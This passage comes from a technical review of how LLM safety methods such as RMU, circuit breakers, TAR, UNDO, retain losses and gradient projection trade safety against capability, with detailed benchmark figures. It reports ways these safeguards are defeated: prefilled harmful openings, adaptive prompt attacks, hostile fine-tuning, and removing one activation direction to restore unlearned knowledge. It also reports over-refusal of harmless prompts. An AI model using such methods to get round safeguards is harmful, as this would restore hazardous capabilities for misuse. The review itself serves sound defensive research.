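| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

The average tax across the five models was 4.5 points for SafeChain, 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 0.4 for OPSA. OPSA also had the best combined safety score on every model, averaging 89.7 out of 100, compared with 85.7 for ThinkSafe and 67.2 before safety training. Both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts lower this score. But OPSA did not always reduce over-refusal. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of the harmless prompts after OPSA training, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

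These results support on-policy methods as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of on-policy training itself. OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in whose text the model learns from at each step, in the loss function and in the instruction that steers the safe responses. More than half of OPSA's 3-point average advantage in reasoning comes from HumanEval, where single comparisons are very noisy. ThinkSafe did worse than SafeChain on two of the five models, which fits poorly with the view that text from another model is the main problem.

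OPSA's safety extended beyond the opening words of a response, which are easy to bypass. When attackers supplied the first words of a harmful answer, OPSA resisted at least 96% of attempts on all five models. But it did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five against an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt based on the model's answers.

Larger models often lost less capability in these experiments, but not always. Training on SafeChain lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by almost 13 points and did not lower Qwen3-8B's, while in the R1-Distill family the larger model lost more. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, training on the original DirectRefusal data made the 7-billion-parameter model lose 47 points on the three tests they gave to both sizes, and the 32-billion-parameter model lose 26. The earlier hope that larger models would avoid this loss does not hold for every kind of safety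 data.

### Does a larger change cause a larger loss?

The success of on-policy training suggests that a model loses less capability when training changes it less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the most detailed case for this in *RL's Razor*, although they studied ordinary new tasks, not safety training. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and taught a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, using many training settings, and compared models that had reached the same accuracy on the new task. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

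Reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but substantially degraded the old skills. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the *new* task best predicted the loss. For the language models, a curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

To compare it with other explanations, they used a small image network that they could train hundreds of times. They trained the network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any output digit of the right parity as correct. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothes. The predictors performed as follows.

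| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Activation change (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest stretch in any direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The digit task also shows why on-policy learning stays close to the original model. Suppose that the network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 18% and the odd digits 10% between them. In reinforcement learning, it samples its own answers and a checker rewards the even ones. The closest fully correct solution drops the odd digits and scales the even ones up to 20% each. If p is the total probability the network originally gave to correct answers, the divergence of this solution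 from the original is

KL = log(1/p) = log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11

A network trained on examples that label every even digit "0" can be just as accurate, but it has to move all its probability onto an answer that started at 18%. Its divergence is log(1/0.18) ≈ 1.71, about 16 times as large.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct solution. Their proof makes assumptions about the set of possible models, and real neural networks don't generally satisfy them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a simplified model with one component for old behaviour and one for new. The KL objective it associates with reinforcement learning is lowest when the old component keeps its proper share of the probability.

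Two further experiments suggest that the divergence matters more than the algorithm. In the digit task, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. These results are consistent with the benefit of rewriting safety data, which also replaces arbitrary examples with ones closer to the model's own outputs.

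Later work has confirmed that reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting, but not that the divergence rule holds in general. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the rule on two models, two sets of documents and two skills. The eight correlations between divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each correlation is based on a handful of runs. With six runs, for example, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The result is evidence against a strong and universal rule, but it doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

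Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, give a reason why the rule might fail. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, on five dissimilar tasks in turn. Its average on eleven other scores fell from 59.5% to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning, and to between 50.9% and 53.1% with three versions of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was better, but still lost at least 6 points. They argue that forgetting depends on how much the model's behaviour changes on the *old* tasks, and that divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when old and new are similar. They prove that

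loss on the old task ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. The bound identifies the right quantity to measure, but it is very loose. For a 500-token response, a divergence of only 0.001 per token would permit a loss of 50 percentage points.

Refusing to help with a weapon has little in common with writing an algebra proof, so a small divergence on harmful prompts after safety training is weak evidence that the model's algebra is unharmed. *CFA* (2026) shows that losses can depend heavily on the training task. After standard reinforcement learning on a navigation task, Qwen3-VL-4B's largest drop on any other benchmark was 1.2% with one algorithm and 2.2% with another. After training on medical questions or puzzles, its largest drops ranged from 25.0% to 38.9%.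 Forgetting didn't steadily rise or fall with model size, because both the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions forgot much more than the 4-billion one after navigation training.

### Size and direction

A change in a model's parameters has a size and a direction, and the damage depends on both. Luo and colleagues express this with a standard approximation for small updates. If Δ is the change in the parameters, the divergence on an old task is roughly

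KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's old behaviour is to movement in each direction. Doubling an update without changing its direction quadruples the divergence. But if old behaviour is 100 times as sensitive to one parameter as to another, moving the first does as much damage as moving the second ten times as far. A large change in the right direction can therefore cost less than a small change in the wrong one.

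The experiments mostly support this. In the digit network, total weight change was the weakest predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that large parameter shifts could occur without forgetting, and that the network could forget even when the shifts were small. Individual training steps that produced a larger KL change also tended to point more directly towards worse performance on the old task, so KL divergence may have predicted forgetting so well partly because it reflected the direction of the weight changes.

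Luo and colleagues directly tested whether it matters which parameters are protected. Their method discourages changes to the parameters that changed most during earlier tasks. With it, average accuracy on the five tasks at the end of training was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the same reinforcement learning without protection. Protecting an equal number of random parameters raised accuracy only to 56.2%. A penalty that tolerated many small changes to the selected parameters reached only 57.4%, so the kind of protection mattered too. Chen and colleagues' unlearning experiments had shown a similar pattern for durability.

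It is less clear how far these results extend to changes in internal representations, which many deep methods make deliberately. Activation change was a mediocre predictor of forgetting in the digit network. But when Shenfeld and colleagues compared language models, supervised fine-tuning led to more forgetting than reinforcement learning and also changed the representations more. They measured how similarly the original and fine-tuned models grouped random Wikipedia paragraphs, with 1 meaning identical grouping. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. This correlation across two training methods doesn't establish that the change in representations caused the loss.

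The direction of change may also explain why reasoning declines so much more than factual knowledge. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on documents, the skills that fell most were generally the ones post-training had improved most: instruction-following, mathematics and coding. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Some scores that post-training had lowered rose again. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on the news stories raised it to 53.9%. In both cases, the models were moving back towards their pretrained behaviour. If safety training has the same effect, the reasoning it damages may be a recent and easily reversed addition, like the refusals that later fine-tuning removes.

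## What do methods that rewrite internal representations cost?

Most methods that rewrite a model's internal representations lower its average benchmark scores by only a point or two. The exceptions are methods that also make the change hard to undo, which have lowered MMLU scores by roughly 5 to 13 points or required a great deal of extra compute. Losses can also be much larger than the average in subjects close to the one that developers want to remove.

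### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, removes knowledge by turning the model's activations on hazardous text into noise. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, fine-tuned chat models on two kinds of text: hazardous material (biology papers and hacking documents) and ordinary Wikipedia articles. Let h(t) be the activations at one chosen layer for token t, h₀(t) the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, and u a random direction that stays fixed throughout. Training minimises

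‖h(t) − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on ordinary text

with both terms averaged over tokens. The first term pushes every hazardous token towards the same long, meaningless vector, which later layers can't process. The second is a retain loss, which penalises change on ordinary text. Only three layers change. In Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, these were layers 5 to 7, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

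The table gives percentages before and after RMU, except for MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (to be removed) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (to be removed) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
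| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

After RMU, two of the three models scored at chance level on introductory virology, although their overall MMLU scores barely changed. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would lower its average by (26.5 + 20)/57, or 0.8 points, which is most of the one-point decline. So RMU mainly damaged subjects closely related to the knowledge it was meant to remove.

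Part of the reason is that Wikipedia articles give the model little information about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retained text was very different from the hazardous text, because similar text retaught what they were trying to remove. They found the same problem in other fields. When they removed law from Zephyr-7B, its accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics by only 4.4 points, and removing physics lowered accuracy on mathematics by 5.4 points, although the mathematics score started at 34.6% and had little room to fall.

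RMU's changes are large but not durable. Linear probes on the unlearned models did only slightly better than chance on WMDP questions, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU had substantially altered the knowledge and not just hidden it. But when they fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the hacking documents, its cybersecurity score recovered. A possible explanation comes from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which reports that deleting one direction from an RMU model's activations mostly restored its coherence on hazardous topics, along with a large part of the knowledge. Much of RMU's effect therefore seems to come from adding noise to the activations, though some knowledge remained inaccessible after the noise was removed. A probe may fail only because this noise masks the information.

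Later variants try to limit the side effects by changing the target. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned the hazardous material, and their scores on a truthfulness test rose. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features of an activation alike, and proposes a selective version for cases where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

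### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers use a similar idea to change a disposition. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted a model to break down whenever it began to produce a harmful answer, whatever prompt had led it there. Their training minimises

a × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b × ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the original ones and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops the training from pushing them past a right angle. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with a and b equal. The method leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20.

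Measured capability fell very little. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K, fell from 68.8% to 68.3%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the six-test average stayed at 65.4% and MT-Bench fell from 7.60 to 7.53. Average attack success across ten conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral. The success rate of prefilled answers against Llama fell from 84.9% to 3.3%.

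Over-refusal was a clearer drawback. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. XSTest would not have been a useful check because Zou and colleagues had included its prompts in the retain data. They also found that leaving examples of ordinary refusals out of that data made Llama more robust but less capable.

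Two other comparisons in the paper are weaker evidence of how safety training affects capability. An adversarially trained Mistral model scored only 61.2% on the six tests, but its earlier training was different, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap. Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers, scored 71.9%, above the original model. But it also had other kinds of representation control, so the gain doesn't show that circuit breaking improves capability.

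Developers who control how people use a model may not need to change it. Zou and colleagues trained a small probe on the same data and stopped the answer whenever the probe detected harmful activations. With over-refusal set to about the same level, average attack success over five conditions was 14.3% with the probe and 11.2% with circuit breakers for Mistral, and 6.8% and 3.1% for Llama. The attackers in this test didn't know about the probe, so the results probably overstate its protection. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* could serve the same purpose, although its signal was much weaker when the researchers inserted a generic token, such as a line break, instead of the assistant-turn tokens. Neither probe helps once someone has downloaded the weights, because that person can run the model without it.

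Circuit breakers don't withstand fine-tuning either. In a later test from the TAR paper, described below, five fine-tuning attacks raised attack success on the circuit-broken Llama to an average of 84.8%, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary refusal-trained Llama.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen refusal without setting a target for the internal representations. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to break off harmful answers and refuse, and protected its capability by also training it on ordinary instructions paired with the original model's own answers.

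They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The test covers general helpfulness, so it could have missed a loss in mathematics or coding.

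The order of the training data can have a similar effect. The staged schedule in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* made models better at resisting prefilled openings.

### Latent adversarial training

Circuit breaking specifies where harmful activations should go. Latent adversarial training instead looks for internal disturbances that make the model misbehave, and trains the model to behave well in spite of them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) gives a version for refusal. Suppose f is the part of the network that turns a prompt x into activations, and g is the part that turns those activations into an answer. The attack looks for a disturbance δ that minimises

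−log P(harmful answer | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(refusal | g(f(x) + δ)))

so that the harmful answer becomes likely and the refusal unlikely. The model then trains with the two answers swapped while δ is in place. A separate term, which uses harmless prompts and no disturbance, protects ordinary behaviour. For more capable models, a KL penalty in this term preserved capability better.

O'Brien and colleagues combined latent attacks with circuit breaking in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They attacked six layers, from layer 5 to layer 30, and gave the attacker four optimisation steps for every training step. They aimed to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology, so they measured the removal of a capability, not a change in refusals. General scores fell only slightly, with or without the latent attacks. The combination resisted some prompt-based attacks better than circuit breaking alone, but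 otherwise the two versions performed about equally.

### TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, trains directly for durability. Its simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first scrambled Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does, and then repeated these steps 750 times:

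1. Fine-tune the current model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, work out which change in the weights would make the attacked model less certain about hazardous text.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack and make that change there. This treats the attack as a fixed addition to the weights, because calculating its exact effect would be far too expensive.
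4. In the same update, add a retain loss on ordinary text.

How well the defence works depends on which measure of certainty it uses. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. When they maximised entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every next token the same probability, the simulated attack eventually failed throughout.

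TAR withstood most of the fine-tuning attacks, but it reduced capability much more than RMU did. The table gives accuracy on MMLU without the subjects related to the removed knowledge, so these losses don't include any damage to those subjects. "After attacks" is an average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Knowledge removed | MMLU before | MMLU after RMU | MMLU after TAR | WMDP after attacks on RMU | WMDP after attacks on TAR |
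|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.7% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 66.8% | 60.7% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

The average loss from TAR was 10.6 points. The version for refusals did worse on both capability and safety. It lowered MT-Bench from 8.1 to 6.3, and attack success after fine-tuning was still 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original model. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that 6.3 is still better than the scores of some fairly capable open models, but applying TAR to Llama would mean giving up a much better model for a modest gain in safety.

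O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two earlier evaluations that found significant dysfluency, loss of unrelated capabilities and weak resistance to fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues later discovered that their retain data contained a lot of hazardous text. They cleaned it and trained new models, which fixed a weakness to certain prompts. The scores above come from these new models, so cleaning the data did not eliminate the capability loss.

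When an attack on a TAR model failed to recover the hazardous knowledge, the model had usually lost its general knowledge as well. This doesn't harm the developer, but a company that fine-tunes the model on its own documents could ruin it if some of them touched on the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated data didn't cause this problem. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score by only 2 points.

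### Distillation after unlearning

Researchers looking for durability in 2025 and 2026 tried quite different approaches from TAR's. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which had shown that a fresh network trained to imitate an unlearned model relearns the subject slowly, also describes a cheaper version called UNDO. The developer unlearns the subject in the usual way, damages a copy of the resulting model, and then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. The weights of the damaged copy are

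θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is the random noise that would normally initialise a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. At α = 1 and β = 1 the copy is a completely new network.

The damage is necessary because matching outputs is not enough to remove hidden knowledge. In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never been trained on the forbidden material. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but the imitator relearned the material much faster, so its weights evidently still held something useful. Damaging all of the weights destroys the hidden knowledge along with everything else, and the imitation training then restores only what still appears in the unlearned model's outputs.

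They measured how much compute this takes in small models. One set, with 100 million parameters, had learned English and Korean, and they tried to remove the Korean. Another had learned arithmetic, and they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For each level of damage, they trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model until it regained 95% of that model's performance on what it was meant to keep, or had gone through the pretraining data once.

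Damaging the model more made the unlearning more durable, but the damage took more training to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made relearning noticeably slower. For arithmetic, the benefit wasn't meaningful until α reached about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than how far the weights shrank. At its strongest, UNDO was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would need labels for all of it.

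Those experiments keep the capability loss small by design, since training normally continues until the copy is almost as good as the model it imitates. When training is limited, the copy loses more capability. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, the researchers used α = 0.25 and imitation data amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. The model became harder to retrain on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the loss comes from too little training, which is plausible given the earlier results, but they haven't shown that longer training would remove it in a model of this kind.

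Distillation also can't repair damage that unlearning has done. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a method that maximises uncertainty on the forbidden problems. Models distilled from the RMU model also performed worse.

### Capability lost and durability gained

Tamirisa and colleagues' biology experiments allow the cleanest comparison, because every version started from the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model and faced the same attacks. The researchers varied the weight on the durability term and tested each half of TAR separately.

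| Training | MMLU without biology | Hazardous biology before attacks | Hazardous biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Initial scrambling only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TAR, durability weight 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| TAR, durability weight 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Some durability required only a fairly small loss of capability. Compared with RMU, TAR with a weight of 1 scored 3.3 points lower on MMLU and 25 points lower on accuracy after attacks. Raising the weight to 4 lowered MMLU by another 7.8 points but accuracy after attacks by only 4.7 more. The headline loss of 12.6 points therefore reflects a choice to push durability close to its limit.

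The table is also evidence against a simple link between capability loss and durability. The initial scrambling lowered MMLU by 7.6 points and gave almost no lasting protection, while the simulated attacks alone lowered it by 4.8 points and provided nearly all of that protection. But the simulated attacks alone left much of the hazardous knowledge available to anyone who asked for it, so a developer would still need something like the scrambling stage. A gentler version of that stage might reduce the method's total capability loss.

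These averages probably make TAR look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Its resistance was uneven against fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and against some learning rates not used in its training. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, its resistance also depended on the order of the attack data.

The other methods are harder to compare because researchers tested them on different models and against different attacks. Circuit breakers and recovery training reduce general capability only a little and work well against prefilled answers, but hostile fine-tuning defeats both. Chen and colleagues' pruning method lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's MMLU score about as much as the stronger version of TAR lowered Llama's. UNDO can in principle avoid most of that loss, but it uses 60 to 80% of the compute needed for full retraining, so a developer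 might prefer to filter the data and train from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

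## How well do retain losses, KL penalties and weight merging protect capability?

The usual ways of protecting capability during safety training, such as retain losses, KL penalties and weight merging, keep the model close to its original version. They often preserve most of its measured capability, but in many experiments they also weaken the safety training or require more compute. They protect general skills only to the extent that the developer's sample of ordinary data represents those skills.

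### Retain losses

Many safety methods add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = safety loss + λ × retain loss

The safety loss falls as the model learns the new behaviour. The retain loss penalises change on ordinary text, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Developers commonly use one of three retain losses.

| Retain loss | Formula on ordinary text | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
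| Next-token loss | −log P(actual next token) | Skill at predicting that text |
| Activation matching | ‖h − h₀‖² | Internal representations at chosen layers |
| KL divergence | Σ P(v) log(P(v)/P₀(v)), summed over tokens v | Output probabilities |

P and h are the output probabilities and activations of the model being trained, and P₀ and h₀ are those of a frozen copy of the old model. RMU and circuit breakers use activation matching. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives the KL version for supervised fine-tuning.

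Activation-matching and KL losses are zero when training starts, because the model and its copy are identical, so they resist change only after the model has begun to change. Next-token loss can change the model from the first step, since ordinary text usually contains words the model would not have generated. If another model wrote that text, this loss can cause some of the damage that comes from off-policy training.

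As a toy example, suppose the safety loss is (x − 1)², where x is a parameter that starts at 0, and the retain loss is x². The total loss, (x − 1)² + λx², is lowest at x = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the parameter moves halfway to its safest value, and with λ = 9 it moves only a tenth of the way. If a second parameter y affects safety but not ordinary text, so that the safety loss becomes (x + y − 1)², the total is lowest at x = 0 and y = 1 for any positive λ. The model then becomes fully safe without changing on ordinary text. A large λ therefore weakens safety only where safety and general skill depend on the same parameters.

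The choice of prompts for the KL term also matters. In reinforcement learning, developers usually compute it on the same prompts as the reward. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that preference training almost always anchors to a fixed initial model, and argues that researchers have neglected the choice of that model. If the initial model answers harmful requests, a KL term on harmful requests pulls the model being trained back towards answering them.

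In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for safety. Without a KL penalty, the models became safe but considerably less capable. Adding the penalty prevented most of the capability loss but left the models much less safe.

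### InstructGPT and the limits of retain data

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and well-documented test of two of these penalties. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) on customer prompts + γ log π(z) on pretraining text

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π gives the model's probabilities, π₀ gives those of the model before reinforcement learning, and z is a passage of pretraining text. The β term is a KL penalty, and the γ term mixes ordinary next-token prediction back into the training. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained worked examples.

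| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF with γ = 0 | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text to RLHF training reversed the whole decline in SQuAD scores and about three-quarters of the decline on DROP and translation. It helped less when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, RLHF lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding pretraining text raised it only to 15.2.

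A stronger KL penalty was not a substitute for training on pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its default value on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward dropped significantly, and scores on DROP and SQuAD still did not fully recover, even with the pretrained GPT-3 as the anchor. This is probably because the penalty was applied to customer prompts, which contained little that resembled these reading tests, whereas the pretraining text covered a much wider range.

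The extra pretraining text roughly doubled the training time. It barely changed which answers human raters preferred, but it undid some of the improvement in truthfulness, which shows that a retain loss can preserve faults the training was meant to correct. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, RLHF alone raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of truthful and informative answers from 19.3% to 52.4%, but with pretraining text the share was 28.5%. The 175-billion-parameter model lost much less, falling from 75.2% to 68.9%.

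Even a large sample of pretraining text covers very little of what a model has learned. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as they had RLHF data, but this was only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus. On two of three benchmarks, replay preserved capability less well than averaging the weights from before and after RLHF.

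### Gradient projection

A retain loss counteracts damaging changes to the model after safety training has made them, whereas gradient projection removes the damaging part of each update before it is applied.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient of its loss on general data is (3, 4), which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Safety training proposes to move the parameters in the direction (2, 1). With a step size of 0.01, this would raise the general loss by about 0.01 × (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) = 0.1. Projection takes three steps:

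1. Scale (3, 4) to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8).
2. Find how much of the safety update lies in that direction: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
3. Subtract that part: (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new update changes the general loss by 0.01 × (3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6) = 0. It still improves safety, but more slowly. If (2, 1) is the negative gradient of the safety loss, the original step lowers that loss by 0.01 × (2² + 1²) = 0.05 and the projected step lowers it by 0.01. The slowdown is large here because the two goals overlap heavily in only two dimensions. A real model has billions of parameters, so an update has much more room to avoid a few protected directions.

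The calculation holds only for small steps, because the gradient changes as the model moves. Sun and colleagues therefore recompute the protected directions every 5 steps in preference training and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning. They use a small set of general examples, with one direction for helpfulness and another for truthfulness. If u₁ and u₂ are the two directions, scaled to length 1 and made perpendicular, a safety gradient g becomes

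g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

The table compares this method with mixing in 10,000 general chat examples and with weight merging. The Qwen model had supervised safety training, while the Llama model had supervised training followed by preference training. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B: StrongReject | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: StrongReject | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval |
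|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| Safety training alone | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| With general data | 70.4 | 69.9 | 53.4 | 75.7 | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| With weight merging | 66.7 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 62.1 |
| With gradient projection | 87.4 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 |

On Qwen, projection kept 93% of the gain in StrongReject and avoided 82% of the loss in IFEval. On Llama, it kept 88% of the safety gain but avoided only 60% of the IFEval loss, so the model was still much worse at following instructions than before. Merging protected Llama's IFEval score better but lost more of the safety gain.

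Surprisingly, training on general data made the Qwen model less safe and lowered its IFEval score further, although it restored performance on short factual questions. The chat examples in that data may have taught the model another author's style of answering, as off-policy safety data does.

Training fewer parameters did not protect capability the way choosing the direction of the update did. Sun and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. After supervised safety training, Qwen scored 51.4% on IFEval with LoRA and 57.3% with ordinary training. By contrast, Xie and colleagues got an encouraging result with a similar technique, though their model had also rewritten its safety data in its own words.

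Projection mainly protects what its reference examples represent. When Sun and colleagues ran preference training on the safety data, Qwen's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. Accuracy was 1.9% when they protected only the helpfulness direction and 3.2% when they protected only the truthfulness direction. When they protected both directions but never recomputed them, it was 1.5%, no better than with no protection.

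### Projection into the null space

Niu and colleagues protect a layer's outputs directly. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If the columns of K are the layer's inputs on general data, and a change Δ to the weights satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on those inputs stays the same. For example, if one coordinate is zero in every general input, the weights that multiply it can change freely. The possible changes of this kind form what the paper calls the null space of K.

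Real inputs use every direction at least slightly, so the method, NSPO, allows changes only in directions that general inputs hardly use. It computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, keeps those with eigenvalues below a small threshold, and projects every safety gradient onto the space they span. Niu and colleagues built K from 1,000 examples of common-sense instructions, mathematics and code. They then trained two models by reinforcement learning on 11,000 safety examples, without a KL penalty.

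| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench attack success | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
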